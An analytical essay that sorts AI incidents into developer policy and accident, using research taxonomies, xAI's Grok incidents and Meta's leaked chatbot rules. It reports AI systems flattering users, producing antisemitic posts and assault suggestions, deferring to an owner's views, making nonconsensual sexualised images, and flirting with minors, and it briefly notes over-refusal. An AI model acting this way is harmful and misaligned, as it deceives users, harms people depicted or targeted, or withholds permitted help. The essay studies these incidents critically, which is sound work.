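# Deliberate product policy and accidental failure as sources of AI incidents

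## What separates a chosen policy from an accident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. The system's developer is the company that trains it and, in many cases, also runs the product built on it. Two incidents can look alike to users even though one system broke its developer's rules and the other followed them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. This went against the company's own published guidelines, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported on an internal Meta document which, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, had permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations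 that are romantic or sensual". A Meta chatbot that flirted with a child was therefore following its developer's rules.

The Meta example is a policy incident, in which the system did what a rule, instruction or feature chosen by the developer allowed or required. GPT-4o's flattery is closer to an accident, in which the system does something its developer neither chose nor wanted because training, testing or engineering failed. In mixed cases, a deliberate choice leads to behaviour that the developer did not want. At least part of the trouble with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, fits that description.

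The difference matters because the two kinds of incident seem to raise different concerns. An accident suggests that a developer is not good enough at controlling its systems, while a policy incident suggests that the control worked and the problem lies in what the developer wanted. Whether these inferences hold depends a good deal on how one classifies the incidents, and classifying them is harder than the definitions suggest.

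When a developer's rules list an answer as "allowed", the developer has considered that answer and decided to permit it without requiring it. Intent is harder to judge when the rules never mention a behaviour, because people outside the company can't tell whether nobody thought of it or somebody deliberately left it out.

### Where a chatbot's behaviour is set

A chatbot's behavior comes from several sources, not a single document written by its developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists four places where problems can enter: the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's input and connects the model to other software. In consumer chatbots, problems can also enter through the content rules behind the training and the product features around the model.

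Developers choose the sources of their training data but rarely the individual sentences. Ezell and colleagues mention a case in which *The New York Times* discovered that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of the newspaper's articles because they were in its training data. OpenAI may well have chosen to train on the articles, but that does not mean anyone chose for the model to reproduce them.

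OpenAI has described how it trains a model on answers after the model has learned from a large body of text. Staff first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then run reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives several scores, called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written guidelines and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

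A weight is also a decision, since somebody at the company set it, but it is a number and does not specify any behaviour. Someone who read the full list of weights probably could not tell whether the model would flatter people. Ezell and colleagues give two examples of feedback having unintended effects. Users may prefer answers that agree with them to correct ones, which encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Developers who reward a model for refusing malicious requests can also end up with one that refuses far too much, which is a mild mixed case that most chatbot users will have encountered.

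Content rules are an internal document that tells staff and contractors which chatbot answers are acceptable. Meta's ran to more than 200 pages, and a Reuters passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison (2025)) describes it as a guide for the people "building and training" the company's AI products. Willison added that such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave. The rules work through people. If contractors apply them when they write or grade sample answers, a sentence in the document becomes a pattern in the training data, and nobody could recover the sentence from the data.

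The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A developer can change it quickly because it needs no retraining, and some of the instructions are quite specific. Ezell and colleagues report that in September 2024 Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet never to call events after its training cutoff unverified or rumours, and just to inform the user of the cutoff date. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

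The features around the model, such as age limits, paid tiers, selectable characters and the memory of earlier chats, are also decisions, in the sense that somebody built and released them. The reasons for them, if anyone wrote them down, are in planning documents that outsiders can rarely read. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, includes a case in which the decisive control lay in the design of the interaction. Testers who check a chatbot's answers one at a time would miss a failure like that.

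Content rules and system prompts record a decision in words, unlike most of the other layers, which makes them especially useful as evidence. A written instruction shows what the developer wanted or would tolerate, but it does not show why the system acted as it did, because a model can ignore an instruction, overdo it, or behave the same way without it. An incident looks like policy if the instruction describes the behaviour and like an accident if the instruction forbids it. It is harder to classify an incident when an instruction encourages that general kind of behaviour without naming what the system did.

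### Choosing the behaviour and foreseeing the harm

Calling an incident "deliberate" can mean that the developer chose the behaviour or that it wanted the harm, and the two are easily confused. A company can choose a behaviour without knowing that it will hurt anyone, or knowingly do nothing about harm from behaviour it never chose. The two questions give four possible combinations. The examples are invented.

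| | The developer intended, foresaw or ignored the harm | The developer did not foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the behaviour | The instructions of a companion app tell the bot to plead with users who try to log off. Staff warn that lonely users will lose sleep over it. The company keeps the instruction. | A city-guide bot has an instruction to give out the address of any registered charity. It gives a violent man the address of the shelter where his wife is hiding. |
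| The developer did not choose the behaviour | A homework bot sometimes makes up steps in chemistry experiments. Testers report this before the launch. The company launches on schedule and a pupil burns a hand. | A bank's bot passes all its tests. A rare fault then makes it show one customer's balance to another. |

Policy incidents are in the top row and accidents are in the bottom row. The left-hand column combines wanting a harm, expecting it and declining to look for it, which the law treats as different degrees of fault. Few developers want anyone hurt, so most cases in that column will involve developers who expected the harm or declined to look for it.

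An incident's row does not determine how much blame the developer deserves. Nobody at the homework company chose the false instructions, and by the definition the burned hand is an accident, yet most people would think worse of that company than of the one that gave away the shelter's address. Some writers avoid this result by making good conduct part of the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that happen although the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. On that definition, a company that ignored its testers cannot have an accident. One must then judge the developer before classifying the incident, which is circular if the point of classifying is to learn something about the developer. It seems better to let "accident" mean only that the behaviour was unchosen and unwanted, and to ask separately how careful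 the developer was.

Some incidents are part policy and part accident. Suppose a developer tells its bot to be blunt, hoping for shorter answers, and the bot starts insulting people. The developer chose the bluntness but not the insults. How much of the behaviour is attributable to the developer depends on how close it is to what the developer asked for. Insults are close enough to "be blunt" that a sensible person might have warned of them, but they would be a much more distant result of "use newer data". The closer the behaviour is to the instruction, the more the incident resembles a policy incident in which the developer preferred not to spell out what it wanted.

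### How researchers classify incidents

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, divide the main schemes for classifying AI incidents into those based on why an incident occurred and those based on what harm it caused. Only the first group is relevant to telling policy from accident, and some schemes in it have no category for policy. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, for example, traces each incident to a technical cause. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that this fits badly when a system does harm without any technical failing. A chatbot that follows a bad rule is one example.

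The most detailed attempt to sort real incidents by intent comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, started from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. They came from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue that relies mainly on press reports. Hoffmann found six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm and put three of them under intentional harm:

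- Harm by design: the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, for instance an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people.
- AI misuse: a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems: the harm comes from a cyberattack on the system.

The unintentional mechanisms are these:

- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output.
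- Failures of human oversight: a person who should have caught the machine's mistake does not. In one British case voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious, reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas on the strength of it.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended and does damage anyway, because of the setting in which someone has deployed it.

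To check the list against newer material, Hoffmann categorised a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 incidents. In another 48, nearly a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not determine whether the harm came from design or from misuse, since outsiders generally cannot tell which model is inside the system that caused it. (Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so the counts overlap.) These 48 incidents are perhaps more interesting for telling policy from accident, because it is unclear whether the developer intended the harm or only the user did. None of the figures shows how common each mechanism is in the world, because journalists favour striking stories, which skews the database.

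Hoffmann acknowledges that the division into two categories is a simplification. Intentionality "is a spectrum", with unforeseeable consequences at one end and obvious intent at the other. Many incidents fall in between, where developers neglected to consider a system's effects or recklessly disregarded a harm that was easy to foresee. Classifying these incidents requires knowing how the company made its decision, and that information is generally not available. Hoffmann therefore presumes in doubtful cases that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

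Hoffmann's presumption is defensible for a researcher working from newspaper articles, and the opposite presumption would be worse, but it does affect the totals. The unintentional half includes an unknown number of incidents in which the developer expected the harm but no document showing this became public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. Without a leaked copy of Meta's rules, an outsider applying Hoffmann's presumption would have had to label a flirtatious Meta chatbot as unintended harm, simply because the company had kept those rules private.

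Products built for profit, with harm as a foreseeable by-product, are hard to place in these categories even when the facts are known. Hoffmann classifies a scheduling system that Starbucks used in its stores as integration harm. The system matched shifts to predicted customer traffic, which saved the company money but left employees with changing hours, often at short notice. Hoffmann reasons that Starbucks failed to consider its staff's needs but is unlikely to have deployed the system to cause them hardship. Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, which are accused of rigging their search rankings to favour their own products. All of these companies were presumably after money, and in each case other people were harmed.

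The different treatment is defensible. A marketplace that pushes its own goods up the page gains because its competitors lose sales, so the harm is the means to the profit. Starbucks gained from cheaper staffing and would have gained as much if its workers had not minded. Under the same test, a companion chatbot whose developer lets it flirt with teenagers to keep them on the app is not a case of harm by design, because the developer does not profit from the harm as such. It is not an AI failure either, because nothing has malfunctioned. That leaves integration harm, the category for an "otherwise functional system in a mismatched context", which is a strange label for a permission that somebody wrote down and others could have struck out.

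Some incidents classed as unintentional also involve design choices. Hoffmann lists crashes of partly self-driving cars under failures of human oversight. But the US road safety agency partly attributed the drivers' inattention to the manufacturers' design choices, and it found many cases where the car handed back control less than one second before impact.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), draws the line differently. It collects risks from existing frameworks, 1,725 of them from 74 documents in the March 2026 version, and codes each by the entity that causes it, by intent and by timing. A risk is intentional if it occurs "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", so a harm can be intentional even if nobody wanted it. If the managers at Starbucks had known what the software would do to their employees'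 weeks, the hardship would be intentional under the MIT definition, but Hoffmann would still class it as integration harm. The MIT definition is the better fit when harm is a foreseeable by-product of a profitable product. Of the coded risks, 35% are intentional and 35% are unintentional; the intent of the rest is unclear. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users of the scheme would agree on new cases.

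The AI Incident Database also carries MIT labels for real incidents. A language model automatically labelled 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. The definition of intent doesn't specify whose goal is meant, which causes problems in individual entries. *Incident 1040*, on Meta's chatbots and minors, lists the cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional", although one of its two reports is the Reuters article about the written rules. *Incident 1146*, on Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, has the same two labels. *Incident 1329*, on the sexualised images of real people that Grok made at users' request, also lists the cause as "AI" but the intent as "Intentional". Perhaps that label reflects the intent of the users who asked for the images, but then "AI" is an odd label for the cause.

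Trends in these labels need the same caution. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker, the share of incidents labelled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The shares of fraud and scams and of human-caused incidents also rose over those years, so the trend probably reflects scams more than developers' decisions. The tracker's makers report that their classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is reassuring about the labelling, but the categories still do not separate a developer's chosen policy from other intentional acts such as fraud.

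One scheme for workplace AI incidents does code the developer's choice. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) attributes an incident to the developers when the system showed a trait that they had deliberately designed and that the workers did not want. This comes close to the top row of the grid. Applying the rule requires knowing what the developers designed on purpose, but not whether anyone wished for harm. Because the rule also depends on what the workers wanted, a trait that both groups wanted does not count against the developers, even if it hurt a customer.

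## What did xAI choose, and what did it not intend, in Grok's incidents?

People can talk to Grok privately, in an app or on a website, or publicly on X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. On X, they tag @grok in a post and the account replies. Most of the incidents since 2025 took place on that account, which has its own system prompt.

### July 2025, day by day

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for weeks before it praised Hitler. In June 2025 the chatbot told users that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR noted in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that this was correct. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually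 true", to use in training. The replies that Czopek collected included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths.

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday 6 July xAI added new instructions to Grok's published system prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". On the morning of Tuesday 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, still described an ordinary political shift, which users attributed to the new instructions.

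Meanwhile, xAI had made a second change that nobody outside the company knew about. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, staff updated some of the code behind the @grok account.

Grok made the antisemitic posts on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called the children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, then recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him.

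Around 6 p.m. Eastern time, Grok began disowning the posts, and an hour later its account announced that xAI was removing them. By then Grok had stopped giving text answers in public. That evening xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI released its next model, Grok 4, as planned. The apology came late on Friday 11 July.

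### xAI's explanation and the public record

xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed a code update made on Monday night, Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). According to xAI, the update restored "deprecated", or retired, instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones cause a behaviour, and traced the posts to three lines. xAI said these lines made Grok put engaging replies ahead of its "core values" and repeat whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech.

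In August xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, repeated the explanation in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that xAI had not altered the model, its training data or its fine-tuning. By xAI's account, the five relevant instructions reached Grok by two routes.

| Instruction to Grok | In the published prompt? | Why it was live on 8 July |
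|---|---|---|
| Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated | Yes, from 6 July | xAI chose it |
| Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Yes, from 6 July | xAI chose it |
| Tell it like it is and do not fear offending the politically correct | No | Restored by mistake, according to xAI |
| Reflect the tone, context and language of the post | Not established | Restored by mistake, according to xAI |
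| Reply like a human and keep it engaging | Not established | Restored by mistake, according to xAI |

The timing supports xAI's account. The new published lines had been in place for more than a day when the code changed, and the praise of Hitler came after the change. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time is also 6 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, when Grok began to disown its posts. Much of the content fits too. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and a bot instructed to match the tone of the post it was answering would be easy to goad.

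According to NPR, Grok itself brought up the surname Steinberg, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. An instruction to mirror users does not obviously explain these remarks, although earlier posts in the same threads might.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody outside xAI can confirm when the first of the three blamed lines was in use, who wrote it, or whether anyone had really retired it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), Simon Willison reports that he searched the history of Grok's published prompts for the line and did not find it. xAI had been publishing the prompts since May so that the public could inspect them, but staff copied them into the public repository by hand. The line's absence may have an innocent explanation, since it would never have appeared there if xAI had retired it before May.

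The explanation also doesn't rule out that the line xAI chose on 6 July may have contributed. Staff deleted that line during the emergency, so they presumably suspected it at first, and it closely resembles the retired line about not fearing to offend. If the retired instructions had once been live, either Grok behaved badly under them and xAI already knew what they could do, or it behaved tolerably and something else had changed by July, possibly the addition of the new line or a newer version of the model. xAI could largely settle this by publishing its ablations, especially a run with the retired lines in place and the new line removed.

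During the outburst, Grok wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". Newspapers and members of Congress quoted this widely, but it is weak evidence. A chatbot generates answers about its own workings in the same way as any other answer, and it may have no information about the company's code. Grok's later replies calling the episode a bug are weak evidence for the same reason.

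### What xAI kept after the apology

xAI soon restored the line about politically incorrect claims. The revised prompts it published around the time of the apology again allowed such claims, provided "empirical evidence" supported them, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The New York Times dated the return to 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. (The company publishes separate prompts for the X account and the chat assistant, which may explain the difference of a few days.) *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that contains the line in its original form. By mid-July xAI had heard the criticism of this instruction and put it back anyway, so the instruction is hard to see as anything but policy.

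The effect of the published prompts is also easier to measure than that of the retired ones. The New York Times tested Grok under system prompts from different dates, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the May prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

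xAI deliberately gave Grok a political tilt, but got only part of the tilt it wanted. Grok's praise of Hitler seems unintended, since xAI published no instruction to produce it and removed it within a day, and it is hard to think of a commercial or political reason for wanting it. A chosen policy and an engineering mistake therefore probably both contributed to the July 2025 incident, and only xAI could work out how much each did.

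How far xAI should have foreseen the result is a separate question. The instruction asked for substantiated claims, and antisemitic memes are not substantiated. But Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that making a chatbot more politically incorrect will produce many such posts. Both spoke after the event, but Microsoft's chatbot Tay had praised Hitler in 2016, less than a day after Twitter users began to bait it, and any developer of a bot that replies to strangers on the same network could have known about that.

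Grok 4 soon showed two smaller faults that look much more like pure accidents. Asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral jokes about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler". Asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and aligned itself with that. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions and should find out its maker's. xAI responded by instructing Grok that its answers must come from its own independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reproduces a note in the prompt in which the company said that following Musk's views was not "the desired policy" and that it was working on a fix to the model. Musk may not have minded much that Grok agreed with him, but the written instructions contradict the behaviour.

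### The instructions xAI blamed on employees

Two earlier incidents involved instructions that described Grok's behaviour quite exactly. In both cases, xAI said it had never approved the instructions.

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found that its system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, replied that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. By this account, Musk had no part in the change. xAI reversed it after users pointed it out. The week before, Babuschkin had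 stepped in after Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, so staff had a recent example of the company quickly correcting what Grok said about Musk.

In the second incident, on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide, though Musk was among those promoting the idea. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made early that morning, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. That month Grok also questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed this to the same modification, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company then promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without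 review.

The February instruction worked as written. Whoever wrote the May instruction presumably wanted Grok to take a particular position on South Africa when users asked about it. Grok also brought up South Africa in replies about baseball, which was an accident and exposed the instruction.

Whether these count as policy incidents depends on whether one employee's instruction counts as the developer's choice. If xAI's accounts are true, the company chose neither instruction, and the failure was in a process that let one person change what Grok said to everyone. Both incidents would then be accidents from the company's point of view, even though someone inside it acted on purpose. That excuse is weaker for May than for February, because the same kind of incident had already happened three months earlier. In February, Babuschkin had said that the system was "working as it should", because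 the prompts were open and users had caught the change. xAI announced a rule about review only after the May incident.

The accounts rest on xAI's word. The company did not name the employees, and the public has seen no log of who changed what. Both changes also suited Musk, since one protected him from criticism and the other repeated a theme of his posts. This doesn't show that Musk ordered them, because the evidence would look the same if an employee with the necessary access had guessed what he would like and acted on it. But if staff make such guesses, the company has a kind of unwritten policy, which an outsider looking only at authorised instructions would miss.

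### The decisions behind Grok's sexualised images

By xAI's account, the central mistake in July 2025 lasted 16 hours. xAI made the decisions behind the sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026 over most of a year, and it announced several of them. In July 2025 it released companions, animated characters that users can talk to. On 4 August it launched Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and videos and offered a "Spicy" option for turning a picture into a video. In a request for an investigation, Consumer Federation of America (2025) recorded a since-deleted post in which an xAI employee wrote that this mode "can do nudity".

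*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from early February 2026, gives the fullest account of events inside the company. It draws on more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and documents. Musk and xAI did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions.

The documents are the strongest evidence. In spring 2025 xAI asked staff who help shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver agreeing to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The Post also obtained the instructions for the companions from the source code of Grok's website. xAI told Ani, an anime-style character, to be extremely jealous, to expect the user's undivided adoration and to be "always a little horny".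 It told another companion to leave users "wanting more right now". These instructions were clearly deliberate, and they leave little doubt that xAI wanted to use sexual and emotional appeal to keep people talking.

Other details depend on a few people's memories. Two of them said that Musk championed a new engagement metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. Two said that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. That team's job was to prevent major harms such as help with cyberweapons, so its size is some evidence of xAI's priorities but weaker evidence of who was meant to check images. Two people also said that safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

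xAI relaxed its handling of training material as well. It had at first advised several teams to skip sexual content when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 the advice had changed. One person who worked on the image generator was told that it was fine to label AI-made nudes. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. That is one employee's impression, but it means that the behaviour was visible inside the company more than six months before the scandal.

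The problem was also visible outside xAI. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind nonconsensual intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X. In June, a post on X about this drew more than 27 million views. In August, a coalition of 15 consumer groups called for an investigation of Grok Imagine. The tool was then still a separate app that had some obstacles to using real people's photos, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

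In December, on the 29th according to The Independent, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and have the result appear publicly under the original. X's filters were poorly prepared for this because they caught child abuse material largely by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal ones, which would not include a newly generated picture.

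On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before that. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that it posted more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. On 6 January, when image posting was at its peak, X's head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history but did not mention the images.

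Grok's written rules at the time were contradictory. They forbade any help with requests that "clearly intend" to sexually exploit children and gave this ban the highest priority. They also told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was under age, as Ars Technica reported in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. The second set of instructions may have had a harmless purpose, such as keeping Grok from refusing ordinary requests about young adults. But these instructions also required the model to resolve doubtful cases in the user's favour, in an image editor open to anybody on X.

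### How many images, and who counted them

Conger and colleagues made one of the two main estimates, for the New York Times. They analysed 525,000 of the images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, using one AI model to pick out images of women and another to judge whether these were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million over the nine days, most likely contained sexualised images of women.

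The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million across all the images. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age from a picture could add to the uncertainty.

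The two totals are closer than they look. The New York Times counted only women and estimated conservatively, while CCDH also counted men and children and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, a definition broad enough to cover Musk's own bikini picture. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* repeats CCDH's caution that it had not looked at the original photos or the prompts and had not tried to determine consent. Neither total is a count of victims, because some users were editing pictures of themselves and some of the people in the pictures do not exist.

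Other counts vary widely. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, looked for images that seemed nonconsensual and reported roughly one a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, which it called a conservative figure (cited in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*). CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. The counts depend heavily on the definition used and the part of the stream watched, but even at the lowest rate, staff could have seen such images by opening the account's page.

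### The restrictions and what later checks found

On 8 January, X limited image generation on the @grok account to paying users. This reduced the number of images without changing what a subscriber could ask for. TechCrunch's *'Among the worst we've seen'* notes that many people reported that they still had access with free accounts. On 14 January, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to put real people into revealing clothing. In the separate app, xAI would block such pictures only in places where they were illegal.

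Reporters then tested Grok again. Conger and colleagues found that its X account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the app and website still made sexual content in private. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make revealing pictures of real people in the app, which is consistent with what xAI had announced. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

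Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that Grok still made sexualised images of people after nine reporters testing it had told it that the subjects did not consent. Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of these images. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar requests from Reuters, according to dev.ua's summary of the test. xAI answered the reporters' questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies".

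The changes xAI made to Grok's instructions that winter are unknown. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated its public collection of prompts on 18 November 2025, several weeks before image editing became available to everyone on X. The company had promised openness after the May incident, but it had stopped updating the collection by the time of its largest incident.

### Which parts of the image episode were policy

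Grok's sexual content in general was xAI's policy. The company built a mode for it, trained staff to handle it and wrote it into the companions' instructions. Musk also said openly in January that, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States.

Whether xAI intended Grok to undress real people without their consent is disputed. X claims "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity, and Musk attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which xAI would fix as bugs. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company still blamed "bad actors" in November 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued it and Virginia argued that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Hacking is a poor description of most of what happened, because users asked in plain words for a bikini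 and Grok supplied one. Competitors' refusals show that a developer could prevent this, and X's own account largely stopped doing it once the company decided it should. Since staff had watched Grok comply for months and xAI then gave the tool to everyone on X, it seems fair to conclude that the company permitted the bikini pictures and to treat them as a policy incident. No published rule explicitly permits them, and a memo showing that managers had ordered a block that then failed would change this conclusion.

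The images of children were an accident by the definitions used here. xAI's rules prohibited them, Musk denied knowing of any naked ones, and no evidence suggests that anyone at the company wanted them. But X's safety staff had reportedly predicted them in meetings and messages, and Grok was instructed to give the benefit of the doubt to people asking for pictures of girls.

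## What did Meta's chatbot rules allow, and who approved them?

No written rule that let Grok undress strangers has come to light, so outsiders have to infer xAI's policy from the company's conduct. Meta, by contrast, wrote its rules down in a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained the document and published an article about it on 14 August 2025, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. The rules applied to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and to its other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including "AI characters", which have a name and a personality and which people message as they would a friend.

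### A 200-page list of tolerable answers

The rules contained sample prompts, sample answers marked acceptable or unacceptable, and explanations of what separated the two. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explained that the "acceptable" label meant Meta would not change the model because of an answer, even if the answer was a little unfortunate.

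The lenient standard mattered because contractors consulted the rules when they trained the models. A contractor who saw a bot flirt with a child and checked the rules would have accepted the response.

Many entries were very specific. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, the model could deflect the request with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. If a user typed "kids fighting", a picture of a boy punching a girl was acceptable, but a realistic one of a girl impaling another girl was not. Whoever wrote such detailed rules presumably thought about each entry, which makes an accidental permission less plausible. But a mistake is easier to miss in 200 pages of such entries than in a short list.

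### What the rules allowed

The table sets out the main permissions that Global News reproduced from the Reuters article, with Meta's response at the time.

| Subject | What the rules allowed | Limit | Meta's response in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | Romantic or sensual conversation with a child, and remarks on a child's attractiveness | No description of a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Called the passages erroneous and removed them |
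| Race | Statements that demean people for a protected characteristic, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | A general ban on hate speech, to which this was an exception | No comment |
| False claims | Invented stories about real people, including about their health | The bot had to state that the story was untrue | No comment |
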